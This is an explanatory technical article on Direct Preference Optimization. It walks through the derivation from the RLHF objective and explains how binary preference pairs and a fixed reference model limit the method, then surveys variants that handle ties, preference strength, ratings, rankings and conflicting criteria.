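# Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization: binary preference pairs and a fixed reference model

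## How does DPO work, and where do the preference pair and the reference model enter?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training data consists of preference pairs, each containing a prompt and two responses, one that a labeller has marked as chosen and one marked as rejected. DPO also uses a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the language model from before DPO training. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and DPO measures this change against the reference model's probabilities.

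A preference pair records which of two responses was preferred, but not why, by how much, or by whom. The reference model stays fixed during training, however far the trained model moves away from it. Many of the known limitations of DPO trace back to one of these two facts. The derivation of DPO helps explain how, because it holds only under certain conditions.

### The three stages of RLHF

In *Lecture 1* of his online course on RLHF, Lambert defines a language model as something that assigns probabilities to text. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability based on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers write this as π(y|x), for response y and prompt x, and call the distribution π a policy. Products of hundreds of small numbers are unwieldy,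 so researchers use natural logarithms, which are measured in nats. If a response's log-probability rises by 5 nats, the response becomes about 148 times as probable.

A pretrained language model continues text in the style of the internet, which is seldom what a user wants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions better and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the team trained the model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors then ranked between four and nine model-written responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking was split into pairs, so a ranking of nine responses gave 36 pairs. The team used the pairs to train a reward model, a separate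 network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. In the last stage, the language model generated responses to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Contractors preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

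Turning comparisons into numbers requires some theory of how people compare. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is, up to a change of scale, the model behind chess ratings. It gives each response a scalar reward r(x, y) and assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

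Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 raises the chance for the higher-reward response to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88%, and a gap of 3 to 95%. Training a reward model on a dataset of pairs means looking for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. This is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the chosen (winning) response and y_l is the rejected (losing) one.

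### The objective and its penalty

The reinforcement learning stage does not simply maximise reward. It maximises reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution is from the reference model's. It is the average of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from π, and it is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For example, if the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses and the policy splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. The number β sets the penalty per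 nat, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

The KL penalty serves two purposes. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a policy that only maximises reward ends up putting all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even with a flawless reward. The penalty preserves the variety of the original model. Rafailov and colleagues add that a reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those it learned from, and the penalty keeps the policy close to those responses.

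### From the objective to the loss

The objective has an exact solution, and Rafailov and colleagues credit earlier work for it. The derivation is short. Because the KL divergence is itself an average over responses drawn from π, both terms fit under one average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, and writing r/β as the logarithm of exp(r/β) lets the reward slip into the denominator:

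$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

This is almost a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator. The trouble is that the denominator is no probability distribution, since its values over all possible responses don't add up to 1. Dividing by their sum repairs that. The sum is the partition function, Z(x), and the repair changes the objective only by log Z(x), which no choice of policy can affect. What remains is a true KL divergence, and Gibbs' inequality (the theorem behind the claim that a KL divergence is never negative) puts its minimum at the point where the two distributions are equal. So the optimal policy is

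$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

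A toy case with three possible responses shows how much of the reference model survives in the answer.

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability, β = 1 | Optimal probability, β = 0.5 | Log-ratio of policy to reference, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 | −0.77 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1.23 |

Response C has the highest reward, but with β at 1 it is the second most probable, because its probability under the reference model is a third of B's. Halving β makes C the most probable.

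The last column leads to the idea that gives DPO its name. Taking logarithms in the formula for the optimal policy and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The optimal policy and the reference model therefore determine the reward, up to the last term. In the toy case, each log-ratio equals the true reward (0, 1 or 2) minus log Z, which is 0.77. Rafailov and colleagues call β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) the implicit reward of a policy, and their subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to it.

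For a real language model Z(x) is out of reach. It is a sum over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 responses of a hundred tokens. Here the preference pair earns its place. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and the subtraction removes it:

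$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

The right-hand side contains no reward model. Put the policy in training, π_θ, in the place of the unknown π*, ask for the parameters θ that make the recorded choices most probable, and the result is the DPO loss. Two definitions keep it short. Let the policy margin m_θ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the policy, and let the reference margin m_ref be the same quantity under the reference model. The loss on one pair is then

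$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta - m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

Training minimises the average of this quantity over the dataset 𝒟. For each preference pair, the log-probability of the rejected response is subtracted from that of the preferred response, and the result is measured relative to the same difference under the reference model.

Because of this cancellation, preference pairs determine rewards only up to a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to one prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the ambiguity does no harm for their purpose. But if a poem has an implicit reward of 2 and a tax calculation has 1, we can't tell from those rewards which is the better piece of work. Explicit reward models have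 the same ambiguity, so Ouyang and colleagues had to shift their rewards to make the contractors' own demonstrations average 0.

### What one training step does

Training follows the gradient of the loss, the direction in parameter space along which the loss changes fastest. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward of the current policy, the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,w\,\nabla_\theta\,m_\theta, \qquad w = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)$$

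A training step moves against the gradient, which widens the policy margin: it pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The weight w lies between 0 and 1. It is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair in the wrong order and shrinks as they come to agree with the label.

Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −55, a margin of −5. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so its margin is also −5 and the difference between the two margins is 0. The loss is therefore −ln σ(0) = 0.693, and the weight factor is 0.5. The difference, loss and weight factor start at these values for every pair, including one that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

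If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 nats, to −55, and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, to −60, the implicit rewards are +0.5 and −0.5, so the scaled margin is 1. The loss falls to 0.313 and the weight factor to 0.269. The ratio of the two probabilities has grown by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, but with β at 0.1 this large change counts as only a modest preference in the loss.

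It is also the right place to stop if labellers pick the first response 73.1% of the time, the probability that corresponds to a reward gap of 1. If many people judged this pair and split that way, the dataset would contain it in both orders. Each majority label would push the margin up with weight 0.269, and each minority label would push it down with weight 0.731. Since 0.731 × 0.269 equals 0.269 × 0.731, the pushes cancel. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the optimal policy's margin equals the reference margin plus the reward gap divided by β. The labels determine only the second term. In this example the sum is −5 + 1/0.1 = 5, the margin reached above.

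The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so different changes in probability can lower it by the same amount. For example, it can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely, provided the rejected response loses proportionally more probability.

Rafailov and colleagues attach some importance to the weight factor. They tried a simpler method that raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. On summarisation it produced gibberish, including one sample that repeated the word "when" dozens of times. In DPO, the weight on a pair shrinks as the margin between the chosen and rejected responses grows.

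### The 2023 experiments and the spread of the method

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2-large was trained to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers could compare exactly how much reward each method gained at a given KL divergence from the reference model. Over 22 training runs with various settings, DPO gained more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier.

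The second task was summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. When human judges compared the two methods directly, they chose the DPO summary 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the win rates against human-written summaries fell to 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. The third task was dialogue, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters and a public Anthropic dataset of 170,000 conversations. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses beat the ones people had preferred in the test data. It did about as well as generating 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest.

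These are good results for a method with so little tuning, but the evidence that DPO beats PPO is weaker than the headline numbers suggest. In the dialogue task, the only PPO model available came from another group, and Rafailov and colleagues could not get it to outperform Pythia-2.8B, the base model for their own DPO run, so the task did not fairly compare the two methods. GPT-4 judged most of the comparisons, although it agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other. More importantly, every task scored the models on one scale, either positive sentiment or an overall win rate, so a method could do well on all three tasks and still handle disagreement among labellers badly.

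DPO became popular mostly because it was convenient. RLHF with PPO needs a reward model and a loop in which the policy generates text during training. It also needs a "critic" network to estimate future reward, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO needs none of these, and its loss takes four lines of code. In *Lecture 6* of the same course, Lambert recalls that when the DPO paper came out in May 2023, many groups outside the big companies were struggling to reproduce RLHF at all. It took them until the autumn to find workable data and settings, including surprisingly low learning rates. Two openly released models, Zephyr-β and Tülu 2, then showed that the method worked, and larger models such as Llama 3 Instruct and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron 4 followed.

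Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, reports that controlled comparisons since then have found DPO to perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning. He also holds that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data. Lambert thinks DPO leads to a solid model but not the best one. Developers still use DPO or closely related methods, including for Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2, all from late 2025.

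### What the derivation assumes

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names four assumptions behind DPO: Bradley-Terry preferences, a policy with enough capacity, no shift in the distribution of the data, and a reference model that is fixed and reasonable. Going through the derivation line by line gives a longer list. In order of appearance:

- The reference model never changes. It enters with the KL penalty in the objective and survives into the loss as the reference margin. Engineers like this assumption, because they can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, store them and, by Lambert's estimate, save about half of the peak memory.

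- One β serves all prompts. This also comes in with the objective, and the algebra does not need it. A β that varied from prompt to prompt would cancel just as cleanly, since the two responses in a pair share their prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and in each case the value applied to the whole dataset.

- The policy can represent any distribution. The derivation uses this when it sets π equal to the target distribution, which is possible only if some setting of the network's parameters produces that target. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, observe that real language models have far too few parameters for this, and that DPO's solution can then depend on how often each pair of responses came up for comparison.

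- All labellers share one scalar reward. The function r(x, y) has a place for the prompt and a place for the response, and none for the person judging. Liu and colleagues list this uniformity among the weaknesses of conventional DPO. The InstructGPT labellers, who had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

- Whatever disagreement remains is Bradley-Terry noise. This is the step that turns rewards into choice probabilities. It requires every inconsistency in the labels to look like a random slip around the shared reward, with slips becoming rarer along one particular curve as the gap widens. It also rules out cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because numbers on a line cannot do that. In the film-review experiment there was no noise of any kind, as the response with the higher classifier score won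 every time.

- The dataset exists before training starts and stays as it is. Under RLHF the policy's new responses receive scores throughout the last stage. In DPO the average runs over the stored pairs in 𝒟, and nothing that the policy would write halfway through training has any effect on the loss.

- The pairs come from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues describe the standard procedure as sampling two responses from π_ref, collecting a label, and then training. The algebra itself never uses this, because the cancellation works for any two responses to the same prompt. What depends on it is whether the pairs tell the training anything about responses that the model is at all likely to give.

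The last assumption, that the preference pairs were sampled from the reference model, fully held for only one of the three datasets in the original experiments. For the film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings from their own fine-tuned model and formed six pairs from each set. The labelled Reddit summaries came from a different model with similar training. The dialogue responses came from a large language model whose identity the team did not know, so they fine-tuned a smaller model on only the chosen responses and used it as the reference. This brings the reference model closer to the data by training it on one response from each pair.

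## What does a chosen-or-rejected label leave out?

A preference label loses information even when it doesn't combine several criteria or hide a real disagreement between groups of people. Suppose everyone judges by the same standard, which of two answers is more helpful, and people differ only because some calls are close and everyone makes occasional mistakes.

A large panel might split 51 to 49 on one preference pair and 99 to 1 on another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, so it is ln(51/49), or about 0.04, for the near-tie and ln 99, or about 4.6, for the easy pair. If one person labels each pair once, the dataset records both in the same form, with one response chosen and one rejected. The label is almost certainly right for the easy pair and close to a coin flip for the near-tie, but DPO starts training with the same loss and weight factor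 for every pair, whichever response was chosen.

Yet the two pairs should end up with very different gains over the reference margin. The optimal gain is the reward gap divided by β, so with β at 0.1 it is 0.4 nats for the near-tie and 46 nats for the easy pair.

Near-ties are common. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) report in *TODO* that 17.0% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of responses rated by GPT-4, have identical scores. In a widely used version with chosen and rejected labels, the share is 12.1%. In data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and may declare a tie, it is 29.4%. One UltraFeedback prompt asks what Ninette de Valois did professionally. Both answers name ballet and the same three roles, and both score 8.5. Only the answer labeled "chosen" adds "Confidence: 95%".

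The label also leaves out how good either response is. The chosen answer to a medical question may just be the less dangerous of two wrong ones. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, point out that two good answers, two bad answers, or one of each can all produce the same label. They argue that increasing the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's makes sense only when the chosen response is good and the rejected one is poor, and that the model should imitate both responses if both are good and unlearn both if both are bad.

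Some labels are wrong. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally hard, that rate would mean that about one label in six went against the majority. Such mistakes are harmful in DPO because a mislabelled easy pair can keep a weight factor near 1 while the weights on correctly labelled pairs shrink.

### Can repeated labels supply the missing strength?

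A defender of DPO can reply that the strength of a preference shows in how often labelers choose one response over the other. With enough labels on each pair, the opposing pushes balance at the right gains, 46 nats for the easy pair and 0.4 for the near-tie. On this view, the loss handles graded preferences well, and the problem is too few labels.

The mathematics is right, but most pairs seem to get only one label. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, say that recorded preferences in real datasets are often exactly 0 or 1, which is what a single label always gives. The same pair is also unlikely to appear twice by chance, because Chatbot Arena's users type their own prompts and a language model seldom writes the same long answer twice.

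A better version of the defence is that a language model generalises, so a thousand different near-ties with arbitrary labels might teach it what a thousand labels on one near-tie would. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe a relevant experiment in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. They used BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a multilingual model, to produce 32 English translations for each of many Chinese sentences, and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. For each sentence, the best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, in which a tiny difference in score decided which one was labelled chosen.

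The team then measured the scaled margin, β(m_θ − m_ref), on new sentences. After training on clear pairs alone with β at 0.1, the scaled margins on tied pairs averaged 0.7, with a standard deviation of 13.2. A scaled margin of 13 corresponds to a preference probability above 99.999%, so the implicit rewards often implied near-certainty about pairs of nearly equal quality. Adding tied pairs to the training data cut the standard deviation to 4.8, which suggests that DPO learned something about preference strength from their inconsistent labels, but it also lowered translation quality at nearly every level of divergence from the reference model.

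Developers usually discard near-ties. The Llama 3 team kept only pairs whose chosen response was labelled better or significantly better, and the Qwen2 team paired the highest-scoring of several samples with the lowest-scoring. This is sensible for plain DPO, given the translation results, but it also removes the inconsistent labels from which DPO could have learned that some preferences are weak.

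### When the best margin is infinite

Azar and colleagues consider a pair that always gets the same label. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 100% preference requires an infinite reward gap. The DPO loss on the pair keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.007 at a scaled margin of 5 to 0.00005 at 10, and never reaches a minimum. The best-fitting policy therefore gives the rejected response a probability of zero. Raising β doesn't prevent this. Doubling it halves the unscaled margin needed for any given loss, but the best-fitting margin is still infinite.

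A single label can't show whether people disagree, and several labels can all match even when people do. If 80% of people prefer one response, three independent annotators will all choose it 51% of the time.

The problem comes from the objective. Azar and colleagues consider policies that maximise the average of a function Ψ(p), minus the KL penalty, where p is the probability that people prefer the policy's response to another one. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both correspond to Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). This function rises steeply as p approaches 1 and has no upper limit. Raising a win rate from 50% to 60% adds about 0.4 to it, as does raising it from 99% to 99.3%.

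RLHF has the same objective, so it should have the same problem. Azar and colleagues suggest that it avoids this in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits the labels. The reward gaps stay finite, so the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model.

In practice, training never pushes the margin between chosen and rejected responses to infinity, because runs are short, the weight factor in the gradient shrinks as the margin grows, and every pair shares the same network parameters. Azar and colleagues accept that stopping early helps. But the length of the run then largely determines how far the model moves from the reference model, which β is supposed to control in the derivation.

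### A loss with a finite target

Their remedy is to use the probability itself, Ψ(p) = p. This is the identity function, and they call the method Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). As *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) puts it in a formula, the reward becomes a response's average chance of beating a response from the reference model. That number lies between 0 and 1, so reward gaps can't run away. The loss on one pair is

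$$\ell_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(m_\theta - m_{\mathrm{ref}} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The factor of a half comes from counting each pair in both orders. The target for the gain in margin is 1/β when the chosen response comes first and 0 when the rejected response does. The best compromise is 1/(2β), or 5 nats when β is 0.1, and overshooting it raises the loss as much as falling short by the same amount.

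The table gives the best-fitting gain over the reference margin for each of the two pairs from the start of this section, with each pair considered on its own and β set to 0.1. The single labels follow the majority.

| Labels per pair | True split | DPO gain (nats) | IPO gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 to 49 | no limit | 5 |
| One | 99 to 1 | no limit | 5 |
| Very many | 51 to 49 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
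| Very many | 99 to 1 | 46 | 4.9 |

IPO keeps the margin from growing without limit, but with one label per pair it still treats a near-tie the same as a clear preference. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out another drawback of this uniform target, which is that the policy ranks a pair correctly only if 1/(2β) is larger than the reference model's bias towards the rejected response. In the earlier example, the reference margin was −5. With β at 0.1, IPO aims for a policy margin of exactly 0, which leaves the two responses equally likely. With β at 0.5, the rejected response stays ahead by 4 nats.

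Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems and left language models to later work. In one problem, the data compared each pair of three responses once, with A beating B, B beating C, and A beating C. DPO put all the probability on A at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when β was large. Viano and colleagues used IPO as a baseline on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. To get good results, they had to normalise for length, raise β to 0.8 and cut the learning rate to a tenth of DPO's. IPO still did worse than their own best methods.

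### Letting labellers call a tie

Letting annotators mark a tie is the easiest way to collect more than a chosen-or-rejected label. Chen and colleagues replaced DPO's Bradley-Terry model with two older models that allow ties. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that judges can't perceive differences below some threshold α. If d is the reward gap, the first response wins with probability σ(d − α), the second wins with probability σ(−d − α), and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson (1970) made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning. Chen and colleagues set both models so that equally good responses tie half the time. At a reward gap of 2, the probability of a tie is 25% under Rao-Kupper and 39% under Davidson.

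For a pair labelled as a tie, the loss is lowest when the two implicit rewards are equal, which happens when the policy keeps the reference model's probability ratio between the responses. Tied pairs therefore pull the policy towards the reference model, an effect that plain DPO gets only from contradictory labels.

On translation and summarisation, both variants could train on tied pairs without the loss of quality seen in DPO. They performed about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and their main advantage was staying closer to the reference model. They were also better at recognising ties. With β at 0.1, the Rao-Kupper version correctly identified 72% of tied pairs and 75% of clear ones in new translation data. Under the same decision rule, DPO trained on clear pairs identified 33% and 87%. Because BLEURT or a DPO-trained model picked out the ties, the experiments provide little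 evidence about ties that human labellers would call.

Guo and colleagues report larger gains from Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization (TODO), which also builds on Rao and Kupper's threshold. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs containing 0% to 30% ties. With no ties in the data, Mistral averaged 71.0 on six standard benchmarks with TODO and 66.2 with DPO. Handling ties can't explain that difference, because without ties TODO is just DPO with a constant subtracted from the scaled margin. DPO's average rose to 70.6 with 10% ties and fell to 65.6 with 30%, which suggests that the scores are unstable. Llama 3's best average with TODO was 71.13, against 71.06 before any preference training.

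The results on human votes are more convincing. When 17% of the Chatbot Arena training data was ties, TODO correctly predicted 78.5% of held-out preferences and DPO 76.3%. Without ties, DPO was ahead, 77.5% to 76.8%. Guo and colleagues recommend setting the threshold between 0.1 and 0.8, but training on tie-free UltraFeedback data diverged at 0.8.

### Recording how much better

A tie button separates close calls from clear ones, but a slight improvement and a huge one still look alike. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset Δ from the scaled margin:

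$$\ell_{\mathrm{ODPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(m_\theta - m_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \Delta\big)$$

The offset grows with the difference between the two responses' scores, and the team mostly used the logarithm of that difference. On a seven-point scale, a one-point difference gives an offset of 0 and a six-point difference gives 1.8. The weight factors at the start of training are 0.5 and 0.86, so the model learns more from the pair with the larger difference. The method needs either a score for each response or a judgement of how strongly one response in each pair is preferred. The Llama 2 team collected such judgements by asking annotators to choose among four levels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure".

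The gains were clearest when a classifier supplied exact scores and data was scarce. In a test of reducing toxic text with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely lowered toxicity, while the offset version cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods' results were much closer. On Reddit summaries scored by people, the offset version beat DPO in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five levels of sampling randomness. The test used only 100 prompts, so only the 62% result is clearly distinguishable from chance.

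Viano and colleagues put rating-based training on firmer theoretical ground. Their first method, RDPO, has the same form of loss, with an offset of (β/β₁)g, where g is the gap between the two ratings and a smaller β₁ means more trust in them. The second, ML-RDPO, adds a squared error to the DPO loss:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{ML\text{-}RDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big) + \frac{\big(g-\beta(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)^2}{2V}$$

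Here V is the variance of the noise in the rating gaps. The squared term gives every rated pair a finite best margin, whereas a pair with only one label has none, even with an offset or a tie threshold.

The provable gain is in how much data the methods need. Known error bounds for learning from labels alone grow exponentially with the largest possible reward, because it takes a very large number of labels to tell large reward gaps apart. At a gap of 4.6, about one label in a hundred goes against the majority, and at 9.2 about one in ten thousand does. A rating gives the gap directly. The bound for ML-RDPO replaces the exponential with a polynomial when V is small. RDPO's error is of the order of the error from labels alone or the error in the ratings, whichever is smaller.

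These guarantees assume that the policy can represent the optimum, that both responses are independent samples from the same source, and that this source covers what good policies would write. RDPO's bound also requires setting β₁ according to how accurate the ratings are, which nobody knows in advance. ML-RDPO assumes that rating noise is Gaussian and centred on the true gap, and that ratings and labels are independent given the pair. UltraFeedback violates this last assumption because its ratings and labels come from the same GPT-4 scores.

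The team trained three models on UltraFeedback and tested each on two benchmarks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. RDPO came first in three of the six comparisons and second or third in the rest. ML-RDPO came first in two, and RPO, an earlier rating-based method that Nvidia had used for Nemotron-4 340B, came first in the other.

Whether the gain survives noisy ratings depends on the trust setting, β₁. The team swapped the two responses' scores in 10% and then 30% of the pairs. Performance hardly changed with β₁ at 1/10 but fell quickly at 1/40, where each point of rating gap counts four times as much. Adding random noise to the scores had a similar effect. The robustness result therefore shows only that RDPO does at least about as well as DPO when trust is low enough. ML-RDPO also works when some ratings are missing, and it still beat DPO when only half the pairs had them.

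Even an accurate gap between two ratings doesn't show whether both answers are bad. Ratings of 2 and 1 have the same gap as ratings of 9 and 8, and Viano and colleagues leave the use of individual ratings to future work. Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO) comes closer to solving this problem because it learns from single responses marked as good or bad, so both answers to a prompt can be marked bad. But in Guo and colleagues' comparison on UltraFeedback without ties, KTO correctly predicted 73.8% of held-out preferences, compared with 76.4% for DPO.

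### Ranking more than two responses

Longer rankings are another source of graded information. A full ranking of nine responses, like the longest ones that InstructGPT's contractors produced, can take 362,880 forms, which is worth up to 18.5 bits rather than one. The usual model for such data is Plackett-Luce, which extends Bradley-Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best response from all K, then the best of those left, and so on:

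$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{\exp r(x,y_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp r(x,y_j)}$$

All the responses share a prompt, so log Z(x) cancels as it does for pairs, and implicit rewards can replace r. The middle of a ranking is informative because a response that beats some alternatives and loses to others has to fall between them.

A ranking gives the order of the responses but not how much better one is than another. If A beats B and B beats C, the gap between A and C must be the largest of the three, yet all three could be tiny. Training on a single ranking also pushes the reward gaps to grow without limit, as training on a single pair does, because multiplying all the gaps by ten makes the observed order more probable. Azar and colleagues' three-response example, in which DPO put all the probability on A, was a complete ranking of this kind.

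Adding scores to the ranking supplies the missing information about how much better one response is than another. Viano and colleagues discuss W-MPO, a method by Gupta and colleagues that contrasts groups of preferred and rejected responses and weights them by score. With only two responses and a small change to the weights, W-MPO becomes RDPO, so it depends on accurate scores just as RDPO does.

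## What happens when several values are compressed into one label?

Suppose response A scores 9 for helpfulness and 3 for safety, and response B scores 6 and 8. A labeller who weights helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 gets 7.2 for A and 6.6 for B, and marks A as chosen. A labeller who weights the two equally gets 6 for A and 7 for B, and marks B as chosen. The preference pair used in DPO contains neither the scores nor the weights.

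A wins only if the labeller gives helpfulness a weight above 0.625. A label for A therefore carries a little information about the labeller's priorities, but only for someone who still has the scores. DPO only makes A more probable relative to B, which also reinforces whatever made A unsafe. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in image generators. If the overall winner is worse on one dimension, such as fidelity to the prompt, the DPO loss trains the model to do worse on that dimension.

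Adding up weighted scores, or linear scalarisation, is harmless if one set of weights is right for every prompt and user. The weighted sum is then an ordinary scalar reward, and DPO's derivation still holds. If the scores above are treated as rewards, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A's weighted sum is 0.6 higher than B's, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 65% of labels favour A.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, object that no single scalar score can match every criterion's ranking of responses. That's true when the criteria conflict, but no policy can favour both A over B and B over A either, so someone has to choose a trade-off. With plain preference labels, labellers choose it case by case without recording it.

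Because the label doesn't record the labeller's reasons, a developer who wants a safer model can't give safety more weight without collecting new labels. A reward gap of 0.6 could mean that response A is slightly better in every respect, or that it is far more helpful and far less safe. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes storing labellers' reasons with their choices, which would also help to distinguish differences in priorities from careless labelling.

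### How common are conflict pairs?

If the labeller picks A, the result is a conflict pair, in which the chosen response is worse than the rejected one on another criterion that matters. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, counted such pairs in several datasets. In HelpSteer2, a set of responses that people rated for helpfulness, the chosen response was longer in 57% of pairs, and these are conflict pairs if brevity matters. In pairs built from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the chosen response gave the wrong answer 71% of the time. For the science questions in ARC, the figure was 58%.

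The last two figures come from pairs that Liu and Yan formed from model-generated responses, so they don't mean that people prefer wrong answers. For GSM8K, the more detailed explanation counted as the chosen one, and for ARC, the choice was based on a reward model's score. A criterion unrelated to the labels would conflict with them in about half of all pairs, so the 57% for length means that people's preference for longer answers in HelpSteer2 is fairly mild.

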